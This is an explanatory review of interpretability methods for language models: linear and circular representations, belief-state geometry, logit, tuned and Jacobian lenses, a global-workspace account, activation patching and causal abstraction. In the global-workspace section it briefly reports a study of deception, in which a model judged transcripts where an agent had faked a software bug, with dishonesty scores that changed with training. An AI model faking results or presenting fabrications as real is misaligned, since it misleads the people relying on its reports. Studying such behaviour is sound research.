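Researchers noticed linear structure well before anyone trained a network on Othello. In word vectors published in 2013, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", and theorists began trying to explain this before large language models existed. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) extended those explanations to next-token prediction.

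Their model of language consists of concepts that are either on or off, such as royal or not, male or female. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The next token then determines the value of every concept. As in the toy network, the logits are dot products, *f*·*g*, where *f* is the vector for the context and *g* is the vector for a token.

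Softmax has a convenient property here. The logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is *f*·(*g*(king) − *g*(queen)), because everything else cancels. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of male against female are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then

*f*·(*g*(king) − *g*(queen)) = *f*·(*g*(man) − *g*(woman))

for all such contexts. The two differences can't disagree along any direction that these context vectors span, so within that space gender has a single direction.

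Real text does not satisfy this condition, since the odds of "king" against "queen" differ from those of "man" against "woman". Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument based on training. In a context that has already fixed the gender as male, "queen" and "woman" should both have probabilities close to zero. Softmax only gives a probability near zero when the gap between the logits is very large, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent brings all the gender differences towards the same direction, the one that best separates male contexts from female ones. If the context vectors also learn, from suitable starting values, the difference between the contexts ends up pointing the same way. The proof covers only this part of next-token prediction, in isolation.

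Jiang and colleagues tested whether the result holds outside the conditions of the proof by training models on data generated from random networks of three to seven concepts. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The difference vectors for each concept had average similarities between 0.97 and 1.00, even though the data did not meet the condition on the odds.

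The theory also predicted that context differences and token differences for the same concept should line up in real models, which earlier work had not examined. Jiang and colleagues took the same sentences in French and Spanish, computed the average difference between their context vectors in LLaMA-2-7B, and compared it with token differences for 27 concepts. This context difference matched the French–Spanish token difference better than those for unrelated concepts. The similarities were well below those in the simulations, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the complexity of real language, so the test supports the direction of the effect more than the theory's account of its size.

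The theory covers less than the hypothesis it explains. It describes only the vectors in the final dot product, whereas most probes use activations from earlier layers. It also covers only concepts that are properties of the next token. In Othello, the next token is a move, and whether some distant disc is "mine" is not a property of that move, so the theory doesn't obviously explain Nanda and colleagues' result.

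### Days on a circle

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude would vary independently, while different dog breeds would never be active together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position always limits its vertical position, however one turns the axes.

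Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and looked at the activations that each group reproduced. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In the larger Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. Changing these activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. The circles contradict the claim that every feature is a single line, but each lies in a plane, so a linear probe with two outputs can read it.

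A circle may come from the text itself. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite work by Karkada and colleagues from the same year for the point that statistical regularities in the data can produce such geometry. A simplified calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose that how strongly two days are associated in text depends only on how far apart they are in the week, with a strength of 4 for a day and itself, 3 for neighbours, then 2, then 1. These numbers form a 7×7 table in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Any table like this is a sum of waves around the week, and the weight of the wave with *k* cycles is

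4 + 2 · [3 cos(2π*k*/7) + 2 cos(4π*k*/7) + cos(6π*k*/7)].

The constant wave (*k* = 0) has weight 16, the wave with one cycle about 5.0, and the waves with two and three cycles 0.3 and 0.6. A model that represents each day with only a few numbers reproduces the table best by keeping the waves with the largest weights. The constant wave has the same value for every day, so the one-cycle wave distinguishes the days. Its sine and cosine versions are the coordinates of seven evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

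This calculation doesn't require the model to do arithmetic with days. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence from Feucht and colleagues (2026) that models may represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with the circle. Here too, being able to decode a structure doesn't show that the model uses it.

The calculation also gives positions only for the seven days, not for points between them. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases about early or late times shifted a day's representation towards its neighbour, as if the circle recorded continuous time. Gupta and colleagues tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, by drawing a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moving an early-layer activation around it in equal steps. The later layers responded strongly to steps between days but hardly at all to steps near a day.

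Clock times shifted the representation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas a push of equal size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

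The circular order of the days therefore looks real, but the curve between them looks like an artifact of drawing a line through seven points. A theory that explains the arrangement from word statistics explains about as much as it should, because these models probably don't contain a continuous internal clock.

### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai and colleagues (2024) began their work on belief states with theory, using the mathematics of hidden Markov processes. These processes move randomly between hidden states and emit symbols as they go. An observer who sees only the symbols can't know the current state, but can work out the probability of each possible state. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state, and it contains everything in the past symbols that helps to predict future ones. If a transformer learns to predict such a process as well as possible, one might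 expect its activations to contain the belief state.

An invented machine has states A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.6 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.2. It then prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each other letter with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with no information and sees "a" assigns the three states probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). After allowing for a possible move, the observer's belief becomes (0.52, 0.24, 0.24). If the next letter is "b", the observer multiplies these numbers by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rescales them to add up to one, which gives (0.19, 0.72, 0.09). Seeing "c" and then "b" would have given (0.09, 0.72, 0.19), so the belief depends on more than the latest letter.

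A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that add up to one. After the machine prints "a", the belief in A is always between 0.67 and 0.92. The same is true of the other letters, so the possible beliefs fall into three separate regions, one near each corner. Each region contains three smaller ones, one for each possible previous letter, and those contain smaller ones still. The result is a fractal, and anyone who knows the machine's probabilities can draw it before training a network.

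The test uses an ordinary linear probe that predicts numbers instead of labels. Since the researchers built the process, they can calculate the correct belief after any sequence. They run the trained transformer on many sequences, fit the linear map that best turns its activations into those beliefs, and plot the map's outputs. Shai and colleagues found the fractal they had predicted before the measurement. Engels and colleagues describe this work as predicting and then verifying that the transformer uses a fractal structure to represent the probabilities of the next token. A pattern this intricate is a much more demanding prediction than the existence of some direction.

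The controls from earlier in the section still apply. An untrained transformer also carries information about recent tokens, so the probe has to fit a trained network clearly better than an untrained one. In the invented machine, the probability of each next letter is 0.24 plus 0.28 times the belief in the matching state, so a smaller copy of the same fractal would be visible in a well-trained network's output probabilities, without a probe. A probe becomes necessary for processes in which two beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones.

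Engels and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from a toy setting. Some later work has moved to language models. Gupta and colleagues list work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) both among reports of belief-like geometry in these models and among interventions on geometry that systematically change behaviour. The first result was so persuasive because researchers had calculated the shape in advance from the hidden process that generated the data. That is harder to do for language models, because nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text.

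## The logit lens and the idea that layers refine a prediction

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no labels or training, because it reuses the network's final step. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied that step to the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and found that the results usually made sense.

Call the residual stream after layer *ℓ* *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>. Each later layer adds an update to it, and the network computes its logits as

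logits = Norm(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> + all later updates) · *W*,

where Norm rescales the stream and *W* holds the token vectors. The logit lens leaves out the updates:

LogitLens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = Norm(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) · *W*.

It therefore gives the prediction the network would make if every later layer added nothing. In the toy network from the first section, which has no rescaling, the lens gives these probabilities for the token after "President Barack":

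| Point in the network | Stream | "Obama" | "Lincoln" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the lookup | (2, 0, 1) | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| After the attention head | (2, 3, 1) | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| After the neuron (final output) | (4, 3, 0) | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |

### GPT-2 layer by layer

nostalgebraist ran the lens on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. After "GPT-3, an aut", an early top guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" for a while and then a comma, though the correct token was "billion". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses. By the middle of the network, the token that would eventually win was usually already near the top of a vocabulary of 50,257.

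Some predictions did not form gradually. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top-ranked prediction only in the last layers.

nostalgebraist suggested two reasons for the general pattern. A layer that adds to the stream leaves most of it as it was, so the numbers tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If a computation needs a total weight of 4, placing it all in one layer costs 16, while spreading it over four layers costs 4. This is an informal argument from the architecture and the learning rule, made after the observation.

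The input token seemed to vanish after the first layer, where nostalgebraist had expected it to fade slowly. This jump came partly from using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another but has a different value if the two are swapped. The jump was far smaller when each layer was compared with the input instead of the output, as commenters suggested. Some other models don't show the effect at all. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens's top token in BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M is often the input token itself in more than half the layers.

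### Iterative estimation in residual networks

The idea that successive layers improve a single estimate is older than the logit lens. It comes from work on residual networks, image classifiers whose layers also add to a running sum. Belrose and colleagues take the name "iterative inference" from a 2017 paper by Jastrzębski and colleagues. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber had already stated the idea precisely in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016).

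Deleting a layer from a residual network usually does little harm. This is odd if each layer builds a new set of features out of the previous layer's, because removing one should then be disastrous. By contrast, Veit and colleagues found that deleting any layer from an ordinary 15-layer network raised the error to around 90% on a task with ten classes, which is no better than guessing. They also shuffled layers in a trained 110-layer residual network, and many of the new orders raised the error only slightly.

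Greff and colleagues proposed that a group of consecutive layers, which they call a stage, works on one set of features. Let *a*<sub>k</sub> be the value of a feature after layer *k* of the stage, and *A* the value it is converging to. The layers count as estimating the same feature if

E[*a*<sub>k</sub> − *A*] = 0

for every *k*, where E is the average over inputs. Early estimates may be far off for a particular image, but not in any consistent direction. Subtracting the condition for one layer from the condition for the next shows that each layer's update must average zero. The errors should also become less spread out from layer to layer.

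They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network with four stages. The average error stayed close to zero in the first three stages, but the last stage consistently underestimated its features. The spread of the errors shrank in all four stages.

This test was fairly easy to pass. Nobody knows *A* in advance, and if the stage's own last output is used instead, the spread must reach zero at the end whatever the layers do. With sixteen independent random updates, each with a spread of 1, the typical error would start at 4 and fall to 2 after twelve updates and 0 after sixteen, even though none of them refined anything. Greff and colleagues also note that a common normalisation step makes zero-average updates likely. The deletion and shuffling results are better evidence, although the theorists knew about them beforehand.

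The same caution applies to the logit lens, whose readings must match the network's output at the last layer, so their convergence is no surprise. The lens showed that sensible guesses could appear well before the last layer, which gave researchers something to measure in language models when studying the existing idea that layers refine a prediction.

### The tuned lens

nostalgebraist later found that the lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. Belrose and colleagues report that it also struggles with BLOOM and OPT 125M, and they identify two causes.

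First, later updates may not average to zero, in which case leaving them out shifts every reading in the same direction. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability the lens gives each token with the average in the network's final output. This is close to applying Greff and colleagues' condition to predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

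The second cause is that the stream's numbers can change meaning from layer to layer. Suppose the toy network stored the stream after the attention head as (1, 3, 2) instead of (2, 3, 1), and a later layer swapped the first and third numbers back. The final prediction would still be "Obama", but the logit lens, applied before the swap, would give "Lincoln" a score of 5 and "Obama" only 4. In Pythia 12B, the statistical pattern of the activations does drift steadily with depth.

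The tuned lens corrects for both:

TunedLens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = LogitLens(*A*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> + *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>).

The matrix *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> converts the layer's numbers into the form the final step uses, and the vector *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> represents the average of the missing updates. Belrose and colleagues trained one such pair for each layer, in 250 steps, to match the network's final predictions. On models with up to 20 billion weights, the tuned lens came closer to the final predictions than the logit lens and had much less bias. The lower bias doesn't confirm the theory's zero-error condition, because a map trained to match the final predictions should also match their averages.

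Belrose and colleagues found that questions Pythia 12B settled later in training also tended to need more layers. For each question in a set of multiple-choice tasks, they recorded both the layer and the point in training after which the model's top answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the correlation between the two was positive on all eleven tasks in their results, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. Baldock and colleagues had found the same relation in image classifiers in 2021 with a different method, which makes an artifact less likely. The choice of lens still matters a good deal. On one task, QQP, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

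### Whether a trained lens reads the network's guess

Suppose that a third of the way through a network, the residual stream encodes only that the next word will be a colour. If red is the most common colour in such texts, a trained lens can learn to output "red" at that layer, before the network has computed which colour it is. The choice of red then comes from the lens's training rather than from the network.

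Belrose and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training the lens without the correct next token, so that training would not reward it for learning facts that the network lacks. They also identified the directions that most influenced the tuned lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed each one from the network's activations. The effects on the lens and on the network had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the network. This is good evidence that both use the same information, but they could use it differently. For example, the network could use "a colour comes next" as an intermediate step towards the answer, while the lens uses it to predict the answer directly.

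In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the logit lens showed "Mars" first in the later layers. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing. Its advantage over the logit lens there came from the vector *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>, which is the same for every input, so the correction at those depths can't depend on the prompt.

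Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues were promoting a rival lens, and they tested a far larger model than Pythia 410M, but neither fact easily explains the result about *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>. A tuned-lens reading from an early layer is better evidence of what someone could predict from the activations than of the prediction the network has reached by that layer.

### The Jacobian lens and intermediate results

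Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, also multiplies the stream by a matrix, but they calculate the matrix from the network's own response to small changes:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>],

lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W* · Norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>)).

The derivative measures how much each number in the final stream changes when each number at layer *ℓ* changes slightly. The average covers a thousand prompts, and the final stream at the current token and all later ones. Setting *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> to the identity matrix, which leaves the stream unchanged, gives the logit lens.

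Suppose the neuron in the toy network is active in half of all contexts. On average, the later computation then adds half of what the neuron adds here, so the lens turns (2, 3, 1) into (3, 3, 0.5). "Obama" then gets 92%, compared with 72% for the logit lens and 98% for the final output.

In a real model, including the later tokens means that a high score for a word indicates that the activation tends to make the model produce that word at some point, not necessarily next. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching the next-token prediction, but it was the best at recovering intermediate concepts that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues knew a prompt required, on all six kinds of prompt they tried.

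These intermediate concepts are a problem for the idea that layers refine one prediction. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. The Jacobian lens ranked 21 highest at first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. Both 21 and 42 are results of earlier steps in the calculation, rather than approximations of the final answer.

The model also seems to use such results. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer became 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of 50 similar prompts. They took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, so the "spider" direction was probably not just encoding the answer "8".

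Greff and colleagues' account allows for this, since they expected refinement within a stage and new features between stages. The stages in their image networks were easy to find because the number of activations changed at each boundary. A transformer's residual stream stays the same size throughout, so researchers have to locate any boundaries by measurement.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5's layers into three bands. In roughly the first third, the lens gives mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, it shows abstract concepts that persist across tokens. In the last few layers, it shows the upcoming token instead. The researchers acknowledge that the first boundary could be an artifact if early layers contain concepts that the lens fails to read.

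They therefore looked for the boundary without the lens. They fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured whether the activations were closer to those for one country or the other. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about the same 38% point, they stayed close to those for one country or the other, and switched sharply between them as the blend changed. Blended words never occur in ordinary text, but two rather different measurements agree on this boundary, which makes it more credible. The last few layers, where the lens's readings settle on the next token, look more like refinement.

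### The global workspace

The paper connects the middle band to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many other processes can read. Entry is sudden in this theory, which is why the researchers tested blended words. They take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

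They report several similarities. About 25 of the lens's word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and these account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, but swaps worked in only 76 of 192 such tests with various concepts, or 101 at double strength. Some processing did not depend on these directions. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model handled a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

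The theory predates the lens by decades and was not developed to explain neural networks. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version that inspired much of the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with one of the study's researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions.

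The workspace account holds that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. This led to one new prediction, that training a model to say something different when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections when someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the model without this training at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

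This is a successful prediction about how a trained model works, but it doesn't explain why training produces a workspace. The researchers suggest that a model whose only actions are words may benefit from storing intermediate results in a form close to words. One way to test this is to check whether models that generate images develop a visual part of the workspace, as the researchers predict they could. They found the workspace in a base model, before any assistant training, but don't know how early in training it forms or whether small models have it.

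## Activation patching and causal abstraction

Researchers had to know which directions represented "spider" and "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before they could swap one for the other. Activation patching does not require this knowledge, because it replaces activations with ones the same network computed on another prompt.

### One patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model three times:

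1. In the clean run, the model receives the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". With invented numbers, the three runs might give:

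| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 7 | 13 | −6 |
| Patched | 10 | 11 | −1 |

The researcher then calculates how much of the gap between the first two runs the patch has closed:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5.

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. Repeating the patch for every head or layer maps where the model carries the information that separates the two landmarks. The map leaves out components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as any that encode that the next word should be a place.

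Ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text. In the toy network from the first section, setting the attention head's output to zero lowers the neuron's activation from 4 to 1 and the logit for "Obama" from 7 to 2.5. The head's total effect on the logit is therefore 4.5, of which 3 is direct and 1.5 comes through the neuron.

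Path patching measures such a route separately. The researcher switches the head off, saves the neuron's activation of 1, then runs the model again with the head on and the neuron fixed at 1. The logit is now 5.5, 1.5 below normal.

### How the set-up changes the result

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, instead of substituting another landmark. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 and concluded that language models recall facts mainly in the neurons of early-middle layers, while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely noticeable when they substituted a similar subject. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they patched together.

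Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. Some of their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who received something. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer give 58% of their attention to the correct name. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally guide this choice. The recovery was 1.04 when they had corrupted the prompt by exchanging names, but only 0.49 when they had used noise.

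They recommend substitution for this reason, though they do not claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, substitution gave the sharper peak. By the standard in the second section, a peak that depends so heavily on how the input is corrupted is weak evidence for where a model recalls facts.

The choice of metric can also change the result. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers in the invented example, the probability of "Paris" would be 98.2% in the clean run, 0.25% in the corrupted run and 26.9% in the patched run. The patch that recovered half of the logit difference would therefore recover only 27% of the probability. Probability is especially bad at revealing components that work against the right answer. A patch that lowered the logit difference from −6 to −8 would reduce the probability of "Paris" from 0.25% to 0.03%, a drop that is easy to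 overlook.

Zhang and Nanda found a real case of this in GPT-2 small. The correct name had a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as harmful only if patching it lowered the probability by at least about 0.027. One head known to hurt performance fell short of this threshold, but they detected it using the logit difference.

### Self-repair

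In the toy network, removing the head changes the output by more than the head's direct contribution because the neuron also depends on the head. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected the same in a language model with 7 billion weights. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution.

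Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. In one example, when attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers normally lower the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after an ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two changes together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted the next token better without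 the head.

Part of self-repair comes from the rescaling step that the toy network omits. Before computing the logits, a real transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A useful head tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The divisor shrinks, which makes the rest of the stream larger after division. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5. If the smaller divisor makes the rest 2% larger, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

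The rest looks like a real phenomenon, and researchers needed ablation to see it, because heads don't disappear in normal use. Its cause is less clear. An earlier group suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, which would make backups useful.

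Rushing and Nanda point to the idea from the previous section that layers refine one estimate. If later layers reduce whatever error remains, they should also reduce an error that a researcher has introduced. This predicts self-repair, but not its size for any particular head. Because of self-repair, a small effect from ablating a component is poor evidence that the component is unimportant.

### Locating a fact and editing it

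In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer where patching locates a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, is also the best layer to edit to change that fact. They edited the weights of different layers and found that the layers patching had picked out were not reliably the best ones to edit, and that edits elsewhere often worked well.

One likely reason is that every layer adds to the same stream. An edited layer can write "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh "Paris" even if it had no part in recalling the original fact. The result means that successful editing can't serve as an independent check on where patching located the fact, though it doesn't show that the location is wrong.

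### Causal abstraction

A recovery of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless the researcher has specified what the activation is supposed to do. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) ask for a complete hypothesis, stated as an algorithm that the network might be following. In their example, a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the hypothesis is that it first computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z*.

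The algorithm is the high-level model, and its variables are the three inputs, the intermediate sum and the output. An alignment map assigns each variable to a set of activations in the network and specifies which activation values correspond to which variable values. Here it assigns the intermediate sum to a location called *L*₁. The map can leave out activations that have no counterpart in the algorithm.

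To test the hypothesis, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the algorithm's intermediate sum is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives an output of 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher runs the base input but replaces the activations at *L*₁ with those from the source. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12, which is not the correct answer for either input.

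Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. The table shows what would happen if *L*₁ contained something else, assuming that every input is a digit from 0 to 9 and all pairs of inputs are equally likely.

| What *L*₁ contributes to the output | Network's output after the swap | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
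| *x* + *y* | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 100% |
| *x* only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 10% |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 10% |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 6.7% |

All four networks add perfectly when nobody intervenes, so their answers alone could not tell them apart.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a logic task in which a network had to judge, for example, that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They had labelled the sentence pairs with a tree-shaped algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. A network based on BERT scored 88%, and the swaps indicated that it partly followed that algorithm. A simpler network scored 46% and showed no such structure.

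*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) treats activation patching and interchange interventions as the same operation. For the landmark prompts, the algorithm would be to look up the landmark's city and then output it, and a patch tests whether an activation serves as the algorithm's "city" variable. Because real networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, the theory also allows approximate matches, and recovery of the logit difference is one way to score them. Path patching is a special case in which the replacement value comes from an earlier swap, as in the example with the neuron fixed at 1. Deleting directions, as in *Amnesic Probing*, is another.

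A network can spread a variable across several neurons. If it stores two quantities in two neurons, but along axes tilted 20° from the neurons' own, each neuron contains a mixture of both. Rotating the activations back separates the quantities, so the researcher can swap one without disturbing the other. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by searching for one where swaps change the network's output as they would change the algorithm's.

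Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also built something close to the microscopists' metal grid by writing the weights of a small network by hand so that it would follow a known algorithm. The network receives four shapes and decides whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two answers agree. Every permitted swap gave the result the algorithm predicted. This confirms that a network built to follow an algorithm passes the test, but the researchers already knew which neurons to align. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not see the algorithm in its weights, but distributed alignment search found a rotation that fitted it.

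Causal abstraction explains what a patch measures. Its definitions apply to a finished network and don't involve data, loss or a learning rule, so weights set by hand, like those in the handmade network, can satisfy them just as trained weights can. Causal abstraction therefore doesn't address why training leads to one algorithm rather than another, which a theory of deep learning would have to explain.

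Researchers can, however, add the test to the training objective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks so that swapping their activations has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variables in a chosen algorithm. This could supply more networks whose intended structure is known in advance.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping a direction can produce the right output by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a network that should output its input *x* stores the three numbers (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, ignoring the first. Because the second number is always 0, information about *x* reaches the output only through the third.

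Now suppose a researcher swaps the direction that runs equally along the first two numbers. With a base input of 1 and a source of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The average of the first two numbers is 0.5 for the base and 2.5 for the source, so the swap adds 2 to each and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the direction had contained *x*. The swap took information from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and used it to change the second, which affects the output but contained no information.

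Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this argument's definition of an illusion would also count explanations that seem perfectly good as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their swaps.

Both sides have a point. The swap shows that the direction can control the output, which may be enough for a researcher who only wants to steer the network. But it gives a wrong account of how the network normally works. One warning sign is that the network never produces the activation (3, 2, 1) by itself, because the second number is always 0 in normal use. Checking whether patched activations resemble natural ones would catch this case, but not every misleading swap.

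### Alignment maps that do the computation

A different problem arises when the alignment map is too flexible. Suppose the four-shape task uses only circles and squares, and a layer only copies the input. The map could recode the first pair as a "same" or "different" label plus the first shape, so that (circle, square) becomes ("different", circle). If the shapes in the source's first pair match, swapping in the source's label gives ("same", circle), which the map converts back to (circle, circle). The rest of the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The swap succeeds because the map compares the shapes, even though the layer doesn't.

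Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. They achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

This is a problem for Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, who want the theory to permit nonlinear maps in case networks don't represent everything as directions. They regard each choice of features as a hypothesis that experiments could refute, but with no limit on the map, experiments could refute almost nothing. Restricting the map to rotations makes the hypotheses testable again, but it requires assuming that features are linear. Another safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello probes. If it fits equally well, the fit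 is not evidence about what training produced.

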